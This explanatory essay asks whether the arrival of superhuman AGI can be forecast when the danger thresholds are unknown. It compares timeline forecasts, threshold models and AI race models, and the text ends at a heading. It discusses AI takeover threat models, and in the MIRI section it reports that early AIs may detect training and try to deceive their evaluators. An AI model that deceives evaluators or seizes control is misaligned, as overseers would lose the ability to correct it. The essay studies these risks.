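# Can the arrival of superhuman AGI be forecast when its danger thresholds cannot be seen in advance?

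## What an AGI timeline claims, and what a danger threshold is

An AI timeline is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. Forecasters most often name artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive work. Some give a single year, and others give a probability for each year. Forecasters include AI company staff, non-profit research groups, academics and users of public prediction sites. Governments, firms and people choosing a career use the estimates to judge how long they have to prepare.

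Much of the interest in AGI timelines comes from concern about safety. A danger threshold is a level or kind of ability at which AI could cause severe harm that nobody could undo. A planner can use an AGI forecast to estimate how much time is left before the danger only if AGI and the danger threshold arrive at about the same time. It therefore matters what the forecast dates, and forecasters date quite different things.

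### AGI and its neighbours

AGI has no agreed definition. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, defines it as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). He has proposed testing for it by training a system only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it works out general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. A system could meet Alexander's definition and still fail this test.

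Superhuman AGI is a higher bar than AGI because it must exceed the best human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, uses a close equivalent called Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines TED-AI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The update's charts label TED-AI as "AGI", so "AGI" in those charts roughly means superhuman AGI. Alexander distinguishes AGI from superhuman AGI and gives even odds that the gap between them will last less than four years.

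Transformative AI is defined by its effects. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, uses the term for AI that brings civilisational change. His examples include AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress and AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned, meaning that it pursued aims its makers did not intend. Superintelligence usually means AI far beyond the human range. Alexander describes it as AI that could produce a century's worth of technology in one year if given control of labs and factories. Other writers use the word loosely, for any AI that does nearly everything better than a person.

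These differences get worse when people discuss danger. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists the events that people have in mind when they talk about timelines. They range from the first system with some particular ability, through AI taking over AI research, to humans losing any power to change the outcome, a visible AI takeover, and everyone's death. These events could be years apart. He also quotes an OpenAI employee's complaint that some people use "humanity no longer in control" as a euphemism for extinction, while others mean a mild and gradual loss of influence.

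### Starting point, speed and destination

Any forecast of this kind has to say where AI stands now, how fast it is moving, and where the movement must arrive. The simplest worked case uses the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Suppose the horizon today is *H*₀, it doubles every *D* months, and the event to be dated needs a horizon of *H*\*. Then the wait in months is

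*t* = *D* × log₂(*H*\* / *H*₀).

In the AI Futures Project's forecast revision of April 2026, the estimated rate of progress and the capability required changed separately. The forecast was for the arrival of the automated coder, when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's director, shortened his estimate of how long the length of tasks AI can complete takes to double, from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the length of task he thought an automated coder must complete, at 80% success, from three years of work to one, because a new model had impressed him.

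To see what each change does, take an invented starting point of two hours and a working year of 2,000 hours. The old settings give a wait of about 64 months and the new ones about 40. Changing only the speed would have given 46 months, and changing only the destination 55. (The group's real model is more complicated, since it lets AI speed up its own development, but the logic carries over.)

If the target time horizon is finite, its exact value looks like the lesser worry on this arithmetic. Tripling it adds about six months at the faster pace, because on an exponential curve a threefold increase takes only about one and a half doublings. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear what time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite value does. If none does, steady doubling never reaches the target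 and the formula gives no date. They have since looked for other measures, such as how much AI speeds up engineers at AI companies.

People also argue about the starting point and the speed. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, contends that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work than the benchmark charts imply, and improving more slowly. Better measurement could settle that argument, but it could not establish where severe harm begins. Most of the dispute over whether superhuman AGI can be forecast is about the destination. We can at least describe the arrival of an automated coder, but a danger threshold may not correspond to anything that anyone is measuring.

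### Milestones and danger thresholds

A milestone is an observable achievement that people choose to watch for. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that puts an AI in unfamiliar interactive environments where it must infer the goal. People also choose the test conditions. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that the same model scored 99.9% when testers ran it with different software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. Anyone can look up the score and its date. The score itself did not make the world more or less dangerous, though the ability behind it might matter a good deal.

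A danger threshold here means what Alexander calls the point of no return, after which people would no longer have a plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate humanity. It depends on what AI could do and what people could still do in response, so nobody chooses where it lies. An AI might reach it by becoming able to kill everyone at once, or by controlling so much of government and the economy that people could no longer coordinate to change course. If AI gains that control slowly, there may be no event to notice. When Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project wrote that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months, one reader asked what would follow if that had already happened three months ago, a possibility the definition allows.

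Alexander gives separate estimates for AGI and the point of no return, which few forecasters do. His median for AGI is 2034. He gives a 25% chance that the gap between the two is less than 3 years, 50% that it is less than 10 and 75% that it is less than 50, though he calls these figures hand-wavey. He also says AI might reach the point of no return early by becoming superhuman at persuasion before it is superhuman at everything else. So even a perfect forecast of AGI would leave decades of uncertainty about the danger threshold.

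A threshold can be hard to recognise even when a company has written it down. Anthropic's published safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic meets it when its models' overall capabilities improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and the automation of research is a plausible cause. In November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, but Cotra thought it already had.

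Her evidence was *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which reports an 11-week investigation by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR put the pace at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which includes the threshold of two. METR also guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, from which the AI Futures Project derived an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7. Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold depends partly on whether the AI-driven speed-up alone must reach two. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, had not seen the redacted evidence.

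This case was favourable because the threshold was a single number, defined beforehand, and the investigators were inside the company. But the number was the company's proxy for danger, since faster research is worrying mainly because of what it may lead to.

### What "unforecastable" can mean

Three different claims hide in the statement that nobody can forecast AGI.

The weakest form of the claim that AGI's arrival can't be forecast is that nobody can give an exact date. Hardly anyone disputes this, not even people known for naming years. Kokotajlo's distribution for TED-AI, as Ord reproduced it before the November revisions, peaked in 2028 but gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then, with an 80% interval from 2027 to beyond 2050. A forecast can be useful without an exact date, just as an insurer can price fire insurance sensibly without knowing which house will burn down.

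A stronger claim is that nobody can give a useful probability distribution, meaning one trustworthy enough to guide a decision. Sceptics can cite 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, which covers the forecasts of five kinds of expert and finds none of them especially reliable, so they neither establish nor rule out AGI soon. Even careful distributions can fail quickly. In August 2026 the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November, the figure the group later drew from METR's report. One surprise does not discredit a method, and a wide distribution can still give a planner reason not to bet everything on one decade. How wide a distribution can be and still be useful depends on the decision.

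The claim that there is no well-defined event is a different kind of claim, because more data would not help. After Astra's release, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that for him "we're there". Neither gave a definition or a test. The *State of AI Report*, an annual survey by the investor Nathan Benaich, ended its 2026 predictions with "AGI 2027", also without a definition. In *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, Lee (2026) asks how anyone will score that prediction a year later.

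Ord replies that a vague concept can still be useful. Hikers on a mountain cannot say at which step they entered the cloud, but it was still sensible to rope themselves together for it. This seems right for planning well in advance. He concedes that it holds less well near the boundary, where a developer would need to know whether to stop.

A forecaster can always remove the vagueness by writing a definition. But the more precise the definition, the more the event becomes a milestone, and the more someone has to argue separately that it falls at or before a danger threshold.

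### The dates on offer in late 2026

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published by the AI Futures Project on 10 November, gives the newest forecasts. The group now mainly forecasts when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. All of them expect this in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Lifland's median had been about 2030. METR's report was the biggest single reason for the change, so the shortest current forecasts rest heavily on evidence that outsiders cannot check.

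Hassabis has also shortened his estimate. In December 2025 he said five to ten years. The following October he said two to three, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026).

On Metaculus, a site that pools forecasts from the public, Anthony (2020) asked when an AI system would first pass several set tests, in *When will the first general AI system be devised*. Manifold, another site, has a copy of the question under the same title that lists the criteria. Among other things, a single unified system must reliably pass for human during two hours of conversation with judges trying to expose it as a machine. The Metaculus estimate was June 2033 in October 2025, and September 2032 in a copy that the Longterm Wiki saved in March 2026.

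The latest date comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026. The institute asked its panel whether more than half the panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and if so, in what year. The experts' median answer was 2050.

| Forecast | Event | Date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
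| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | TED-AI, better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Automated coder | Medians of mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) and mid-2030 (Lifland) | None stated |
| Hassabis, October 2026, in Tom's Guide | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 | None stated |
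| Metaculus, March 2026, in Longterm Wiki | One system that passes a fixed set of tests | September 2032 | None stated |
| Alexander, undated | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 | None stated |
| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | AI that beats top-tenth experts at 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost (as Lee gives it) | Expert median 2050 | Most panellists agree before 2100 that AGI exists |

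Differing definitions don't explain the whole spread in forecasts, because the forecasters also disagree about what will happen. TED-AI is a harder standard than the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI, yet the people who forecast TED-AI expect it decades sooner. Some of the gap may be timing, since the institute surveyed its panel in April and May, before METR's report, and *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) finds that most forecasts of the past 18 months were too slow. But Kokotajlo's median was already around 2030 before the report. Not everyone who worries about AI holds the shortest timelines. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the consensus even among safety researchers as being that extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months.

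People take four positions on what to make of such numbers. One is that nobody can know the date that matters, because there are many danger thresholds, nobody knows where they are, and there will be no agreed signal when a developer crosses one. Trend forecasters think that extrapolating measured progress to a stated endpoint gives dates good enough to act on. Ord accepts forecasting but thinks an honest estimate spans decades (his own median for transformative AI is 2038). Some critics would stop dating AGI altogether and ask instead when particular abilities will arrive and what people will do with them.

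## The case that the date cannot be known: many thresholds and no agreed alarm

One way to picture AI development is as a race towards many hidden finish lines. Each is a danger threshold, and crossing any one would be enough for a catastrophe. The argument built on this picture has four premises, which come from different writers.

1. Several different capabilities could each be enough for a catastrophe. Forethought's researchers, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, list takeover by misaligned AI, takeover by whichever people control a superintelligence, and new means of destruction such as bioweapons and drone swarms.
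2. Nobody knows how far off these capabilities are. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who run the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, write in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* that "we're flying blind".
3. Some dangerous capabilities are on nobody's list. Forethought's own list leaves room for "technologies we haven't yet concretely anticipated".
4. A developer may cross a danger threshold before anyone realises. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares leads, holds in *The Problem* that developers have no reliable way to spot early warning signs.

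The conclusion is that nobody can name the date, and that it may pass unnoticed.

Some of these routes to catastrophe may not involve AGI at all. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an AI alignment researcher, gives the example of a fairly narrow AI that only searches through arrangements of atoms. He thinks such an AI would threaten humanity's existence if it found a way to manufacture things with atomic precision.

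The claim that nobody knows how far away the thresholds are relies on an analogy with human evolution. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that, anatomically, a human brain is mostly an ape's brain made three or four times larger. It grew in small steps, yet a huge gap in ability opened quickly by evolutionary standards. They argue that because nobody understands what produced general intelligence in our ancestors, nobody knows what to look for in an AI. The analogy shows that small steps can add up to a difference in kind. It is weaker evidence about AI, because developers test their systems along the way, which nobody did with our ancestors.

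MIRI argues that a threshold can pass unnoticed because AIs are clumsy when they first cross it. The first AIs to notice that they are in training and plot to deceive their evaluators are bad at it, so some observers decide that the behaviour is harmless.

### Easy calls and hard calls

People who make this argument still predict some things. In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, also on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish easy calls from hard calls. Their easy call, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), is that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it. They consider the date a hard call and decline to predict it.

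Their example is Leo Szilard, the first person to predict nuclear chain reactions. In 1939 he wrote a letter to warn the United States about nuclear weapons. It would have been useful to add that the first one would be ready to test in six years, but he could not have known that.

Szilard's letter was a warning worth giving even without a date, but it does not justify giving up on forecasting.

 

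In 1939 nobody had yet produced a nuclear chain reaction, so there was no progress to measure. AI forecasters have years of measurements, although these may be of the wrong thing.

People who hold this view still consider some dates more likely than others. MIRI, in a text it first posted in February 2025, was uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would have been moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. But they deny that anyone can narrow this loose forecast enough to wait safely, which is one reason they want governments to halt development.

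### Smoke under the door

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky had argued against waiting for a signal. He began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Among students sitting alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those sitting with two actors who feigned apathy.

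Latané and Darley also tested eight groups of three real participants. If each person had been as likely to report the smoke as the students who sat alone, someone would have reported it in about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). Someone did so in three of the eight groups (38%), according to the 1968 paper, as quoted by a commenter on *Beyond fire alarms*, an essay replying to Yudkowsky. Only one of the 24 people reported the smoke in the first four minutes.

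Yudkowsky thinks the people who sat still were mainly afraid of looking foolish. Each tried to look calm while checking on the others, and saw only calm faces. He argues that smoke is better evidence of fire than an alarm, because most alarms are false. But an alarm creates common knowledge. Everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody loses face by leaving.

Yudkowsky expects the signs of AGI to stay arguable. When the computer Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, people learned something about AI, but also that chess takes less general ability than many had supposed. AlphaGo later won at Go with more general methods, and he took that more seriously. But he could not say how long before AGI a computer usually becomes Go champion, because we have only one planet's history as evidence.

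Yudkowsky's historical cases concern people who were about to succeed. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives the figure as a thousand years. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky thinks such mistakes happen because "I don't see how to do this" feels much the same whether the answer is two years away or fifty. People who know less than the leading team will be even more surprised.

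We cannot estimate how often such surprises happen from two cases chosen because they surprised people, and Yudkowsky grants that some people said "decades" when it really was decades. Fermi also left a 10% chance that he was wrong, so he was not claiming impossibility. The comparison between Fermi and Szilard seems more telling. In the same year, Szilard was writing to warn about the bomb while Fermi thought the physics probably wouldn't work, and an outsider would have struggled to know which of them to believe.

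Yudkowsky also describes a conference panel at which most of the well-known AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, they tentatively gave two answers. One was a robot that empties a dishwasher without breaking the dishes. The other was a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences where it takes common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. The best score had been 50 to 60%, and within months a new paper reached about 70%.

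Yudkowsky was criticizing people who were confident that AGI was far away, and he complained that they had no model of future progress. That complaint does not apply to the AI Futures Project, which publishes its models. He also thought that saying AGI was ten years away might not become acceptable until very shortly before the end. By October 2026, Hassabis was saying it was two to three years away, so either the end is very near or the taboo was weaker than Yudkowsky thought. His prediction that experts would keep disagreeing has been right so far.

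### Grace's reply

Katja Grace (2021) answered that people seldom wait for this sort of alarm, even in fires. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, the participant surrounded by actors stayed put even though an alarm was ringing. In another film, people heard an alarm and waited for someone to tell them what to do. She suspects that alarms help mostly by alerting people who haven't noticed the fire, and that when people do file out of a building, they often do so because an authority expects them to.

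Grace thinks the normal process is more gradual. Someone asks whether anyone else can smell burning, someone else goes to look, and the group becomes more or less worried. Scientists' concern about recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, began with a few people and grew until it led to the Asilomar conference. Concern about the ozone layer also grew before the US National Academy of Sciences backed the theory of ozone depletion in 1976. Grace knows of no single event in either case that made it acceptable to worry.

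A commenter on *Beyond fire alarms* accepted that natural alarms are rare and thought this was bad news. The commenter asked why, if people cope so well without them, COVID-19 got so bad and the Challenger and Chernobyl disasters happened. Grace's examples show that people can act on ambiguous evidence, but not that they will act before a danger threshold is crossed.

Grace's most useful point is that people build fire alarms. They decide how much smoke should set one off and what everyone should then do, and they can decide calmly because there is no fire yet. She suggests, not very seriously, that sirens should sound when GPT-7 arrives and continue until the responsible authorities have checked that it is safe. But she notes that an authority's alarm isn't necessarily better calibrated than anyone else's judgement. Her proposal could spare people embarrassment, but whoever sets the alarm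 still has to guess where the danger begins.

Yudkowsky offers a way to tell embarrassment from real doubt about dates. Suppose you think AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within some number of years, and this feels too uncertain to act on. If acting feels easier when you imagine that everyone else believes the same and agrees on what to do, you were held back by embarrassment rather than doubt about the date.

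### What many thresholds do to a forecast

The many-thresholds argument sounds as though each extra threshold makes the date harder to predict. Simple arithmetic gives a different answer.

Take five routes to catastrophe, each with a 10% chance that a developer crosses its threshold within three years. If the routes are independent, the chance that developers cross at least one is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

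If the routes are fully correlated, so that developers cross all five thresholds or none, the chance is still 10%. The more closely the routes are linked, the less their number raises the chance.

A different example shows the effect on the date. Suppose the wait for each threshold follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 20 years, so the chance of crossing it at any moment stays the same if it hasn't already been crossed. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, is then also 20 years, and the middle 80% of outcomes spans about 44 years. With five independent thresholds, the combined rate is five times higher, so the wait for the first crossing has a mean and standard deviation of 4 years, and the middle 80% of outcomes spans about 9 years.

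| Routes | Mean wait for the first crossing | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| One | 20 years | 20 years |
| Five, fully correlated | 20 years | 20 years |
| Five, independent | 4 years | 4 years |
| Either one or ten independent routes, at even odds | 11 years | 17 years |

Having many known, independent thresholds makes the first crossing earlier and reduces its spread in years, though not relative to the mean. But if a forecaster doesn't know whether there is one threshold or ten, most of the lost spread returns, as the last row of the table shows. Not knowing how far away the thresholds are, or how closely they are linked, has a similar effect.

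If an event has the same chance of happening at every step, you get no warning that the wait is about to end. Someone rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1 expects to need twenty more rolls at the start, and still expects to need twenty more just before the 1 comes up. This is close to Yudkowsky's claim that people will remain in much the same state of knowledge until very near the end.

A forecaster who doesn't know the number of routes can learn from waiting, though. If she starts with even odds on one route or ten and sees four years pass without a crossing, she should now be about 86% confident that there is only one. But this works only if she would have noticed a crossing. If a threshold may pass unnoticed, she can't take reassurance from years in which she observed no crossing.

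If a forecaster has judged the routes on her list correctly, adding one she missed can only make the first crossing earlier or leave its date unchanged. The argument from unlisted dangers is therefore a better reason to distrust late dates than early ones.

The hardest thing to judge may be how closely the routes are linked. The dangers on Forethought's list would all come from an intelligence explosion, a burst of very fast progress as AI improves AI. If most routes depend on that burst, they are highly correlated, and a forecaster would do better to forecast when the burst would happen than to count the dangers.

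### When every step is necessary

The opposite structure is a chain, in which nothing happens until every step is complete. Benson-Tilsen thinks AGI will come from combining a set of significant ideas about intelligence, and that we probably still lack some of them. Nobody can predict when someone will have the missing ideas. He argues that hiring more researchers helps only a little when one insight has to come before the next. He also argues that AGI isn't necessarily close just because no obstacle is in sight, since a bridge needs more than the absence of obstacles to stay up.

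Suppose AGI needs five more ideas in sequence, each with an exponential wait averaging four years. The total wait has a mean of 20 years and a standard deviation of about 9. If the number of missing ideas is instead equally likely to be any number from one to ten, the mean is 22 years and the standard deviation is about 15. Here too, much of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how many ideas are missing.

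Benson-Tilsen nonetheless gave a median of around 2075, though he said he had more or less made up his numbers. Yudkowsky drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same ignorance. He argued that to know AGI is decades away, you would have to know which pieces are missing and how hard they are to find.

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) develops the chain of steps furthest. It estimates the chance of each step happening by 2043, given that the earlier ones have happened. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders entered the paper in a contest that defined transformative AGI as, roughly, AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less.

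| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% |
| Industry invents cheap, good robots and scales them up | 60% |
| Industry massively expands production of chips and power | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
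| AI-caused delays do not derail it | 90% |
| Wars do not derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% |

Multiplying these gives 0.4%. No single step looks absurdly unlikely, and the tiny result comes mostly from having ten of them.

Critics objected to that method. Yudkowsky had already named a "multiple-stage fallacy", in which someone lists enough stages to make almost anything look improbable and overlooks other possible routes to the outcome. A commenter on *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* thought it premature to call this a fallacy, since Yudkowsky had relied on two examples: Nate Silver's six-stage analysis of Donald Trump's chances, which turned out clearly wrong, and the commenter's own estimate for cryonics, which nobody can check yet.

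It seems more useful to ask whether each step is necessary. Another reader, in the forum discussion of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, agreed that AI learns much more slowly than people but expected it to transform the world long before it caught up. If that reader is right, the step that requires AI to learn faster than people, which the paper gives a 40% chance, does not belong in the chain.

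Whether to use a model with a chain of required steps or one with separate routes depends on the event being forecast. An economy in which AI does nearly all valuable work needs cheap computing, robots and a great many chips. A catastrophe that only has to happen once may need none of these, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders accept that cost and scale are irrelevant to it. Without the three steps on cost, robots and chips, their figures multiply to about 9%, though this is not the probability of a catastrophe, which would need further steps. Their estimate for transformative AGI could therefore be right and still be of little use for forecasting the first danger threshold.

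In practice, each route to catastrophe probably takes a few steps. For instance, someone would still have to make and release an AI-designed pathogen. If there are five independent routes, each with three steps that each have a 50% chance of happening, any one route has a 12.5% chance of being completed, and the chance that at least one is completed is 49%. If all five routes share one of their steps, that chance falls to 38%, and forecasters can watch for the shared step.

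## Whether developers take the easiest route, and what that does to forecasts

If several routes to catastrophe share a step, it helps to know which steps developers will take next. A common answer is that competing developers follow the path of least resistance, pursuing whichever capability is cheapest, quickest or most profitable to obtain next. On this view, capabilities arrive in order of ease, and nobody arranges that order for safety. Developers would cross a danger threshold whenever the easiest next capability was beyond one.

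The claim that developers take the easiest route is true by definition if "easiest" just means whatever came first. To test it, we need a way to judge ease beforehand, and the best candidate is whether a computer can check the answer.

### Training on answers that a computer can check

Much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming comes from reinforcement learning. The AI attempts a problem many times, a program marks each attempt, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. The program can compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with a known one, or run tests on code. Because no person has to mark the attempts, developers can repeat this process as often as they can afford to.

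Most work has no such check. Toby Ord gives the example of running a café at a profit, which an AI could learn in the same way only by first running 100,000 unprofitable cafés. He adds that there is little theory about how AI would become superhuman at such skills.

The result is an uneven set of abilities, which researchers often call "jagged". An AI can beat most experts at one task and do badly at another that people find no harder. Ord sees this even within mathematics. He was impressed when an AI disproved a famous conjecture of Paul Erdős by connecting two areas that mathematicians had not known to be related. But as of July 2026 he had not seen AI decide which questions are worth asking or invent a new branch of mathematics, as Claude Shannon did with information theory, though he doesn't claim that it never will.

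Scientists' use of AI is uneven too. IT之家's *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥* reports on Anthropic's study of 207,000 research sessions with its Claude models in August and September 2026.

| Task | Share of researchers' working time | Share of Claude research sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% |
| Writing and communication | 16% | 32% |
| Data collection | 28.6% | 11.5% |
| Forming ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% |

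These figures measure use, which is only a rough guide to ability. Some scientists may prefer to think of their own hypotheses. The figure for writing also doesn't fit the simplest account, that a task is easy for AI only if a computer can check the answer. No program can reliably judge prose, but AI learned to write by imitating the enormous amount of text that already existed. A forecast based only on that account would have put fluent writing much later than it came.

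### Why competitors don't choose a safer order

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, compares AI development to a race through a minefield in which a single mine could endanger all the racers. A company that moves too fast may cause a catastrophe, but if it moves too slowly, a less careful company may cause one instead. Two companies that both want to be careful could still hurry because each fears the other. Karnofsky also points out that making AI safe enough to sell could take much less work than making sure it poses no hidden catastrophic danger. A company in a hurry may skip the extra work even if it adds only 10% to the total.

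*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this kind of race mathematically. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams.

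Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. They all choose the same *s*, so each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team wins, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

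*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*),

or at total safety if this comes to more than 1. So teams take fewer precautions when there are more of them, when they like each other less, and when skill matters less compared with risk-taking (a low *μ*).

Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when teams know their own capability, and when they know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for *μ* = 2:

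| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, information makes the race more dangerous in the model. A team that knows it is behind, or that a rival is close, has a reason to skimp on safety. Armstrong and colleagues thought that real AI teams in 2013 were close to the model's no-information case, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be or which route would lead there. If the model is right, the ignorance that makes AI hard to forecast also makes the race less dangerous, and better public measurements of who is ahead could do some harm.

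The model explains why a developer might skimp on safety, but it does not predict which capability comes next. It also has a single finish line that everyone recognises, and only the winner can cause a disaster, whereas in Karnofsky's minefield any racer can step on a mine. The real contest is not a pure race either, since OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in 2026 over safety concerns.

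The incentive to race also depends on what people think the winner gets. The essay *The Hopium Wars* argues against a plan for the United States and its allies to reach AGI before China. The winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but the essay calls the AGI race a "suicide race", which both sides lose if either finishes, because developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. It proposes safety standards that would let companies sell AI tools that people can control, but not deploy AGI until they had shown they could control it. Companies would then have a commercial reason to work on control. If that worked, the most profitable route would change, so a forecaster who assumes developers follow the path of least resistance also has to forecast regulation.

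### AI research is on the easy route

AI research involves a lot of programming, and many of its experiments produce a score. If developers automate what is easy to check, they should automate much of their own work early. They also understand that work better than any other, and speeding it up helps with everything else they do. In Anthropic's study of scientists, AI and machine learning researchers were 1.2% of the world's researchers but accounted for 15.2% of the research sessions in Claude Code, the company's programming tool.

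The companies' own figures show the same trend. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a benchmark in which an AI must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. AI succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the benchmark fifteen months later. Anthropic also reported that Claude wrote 80% of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. By September, Anthropic claimed that Claude led about a quarter of its research and development, up from under 1% in February, according to Campbell (2026) in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. However, Anthropic's own models made these ratings.

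OpenAI announced in September that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028, and The Indian Express quotes the company as saying it is "making strong progress".

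All of these figures are self-reported, and none of them tells us how much faster AI research is going. An AI could write nearly all the code and leave the pace almost unchanged if something else was holding the work up. At Anthropic, people now struggle to review code as fast as Claude produces it. Anthropic calls this an example of Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *k* times faster and the rest no faster, the whole goes

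1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*)

times faster. Anthropic staff who used its best internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. If that were true of half the work, and the other half went no faster, the overall speed-up would be only about 1.8. (The staff may also be wrong about themselves, since the figure comes from interviews and informal polls.)

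In September Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of its pace. METR's November estimate of a 1.9-fold speedup is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes models from other companies. METR also warned that its index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.

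The tasks that are easiest to train on are also the easiest to turn into benchmarks, so an index built from those tasks will probably rise faster than ability at other tasks.

### What the easy route lets forecasters predict

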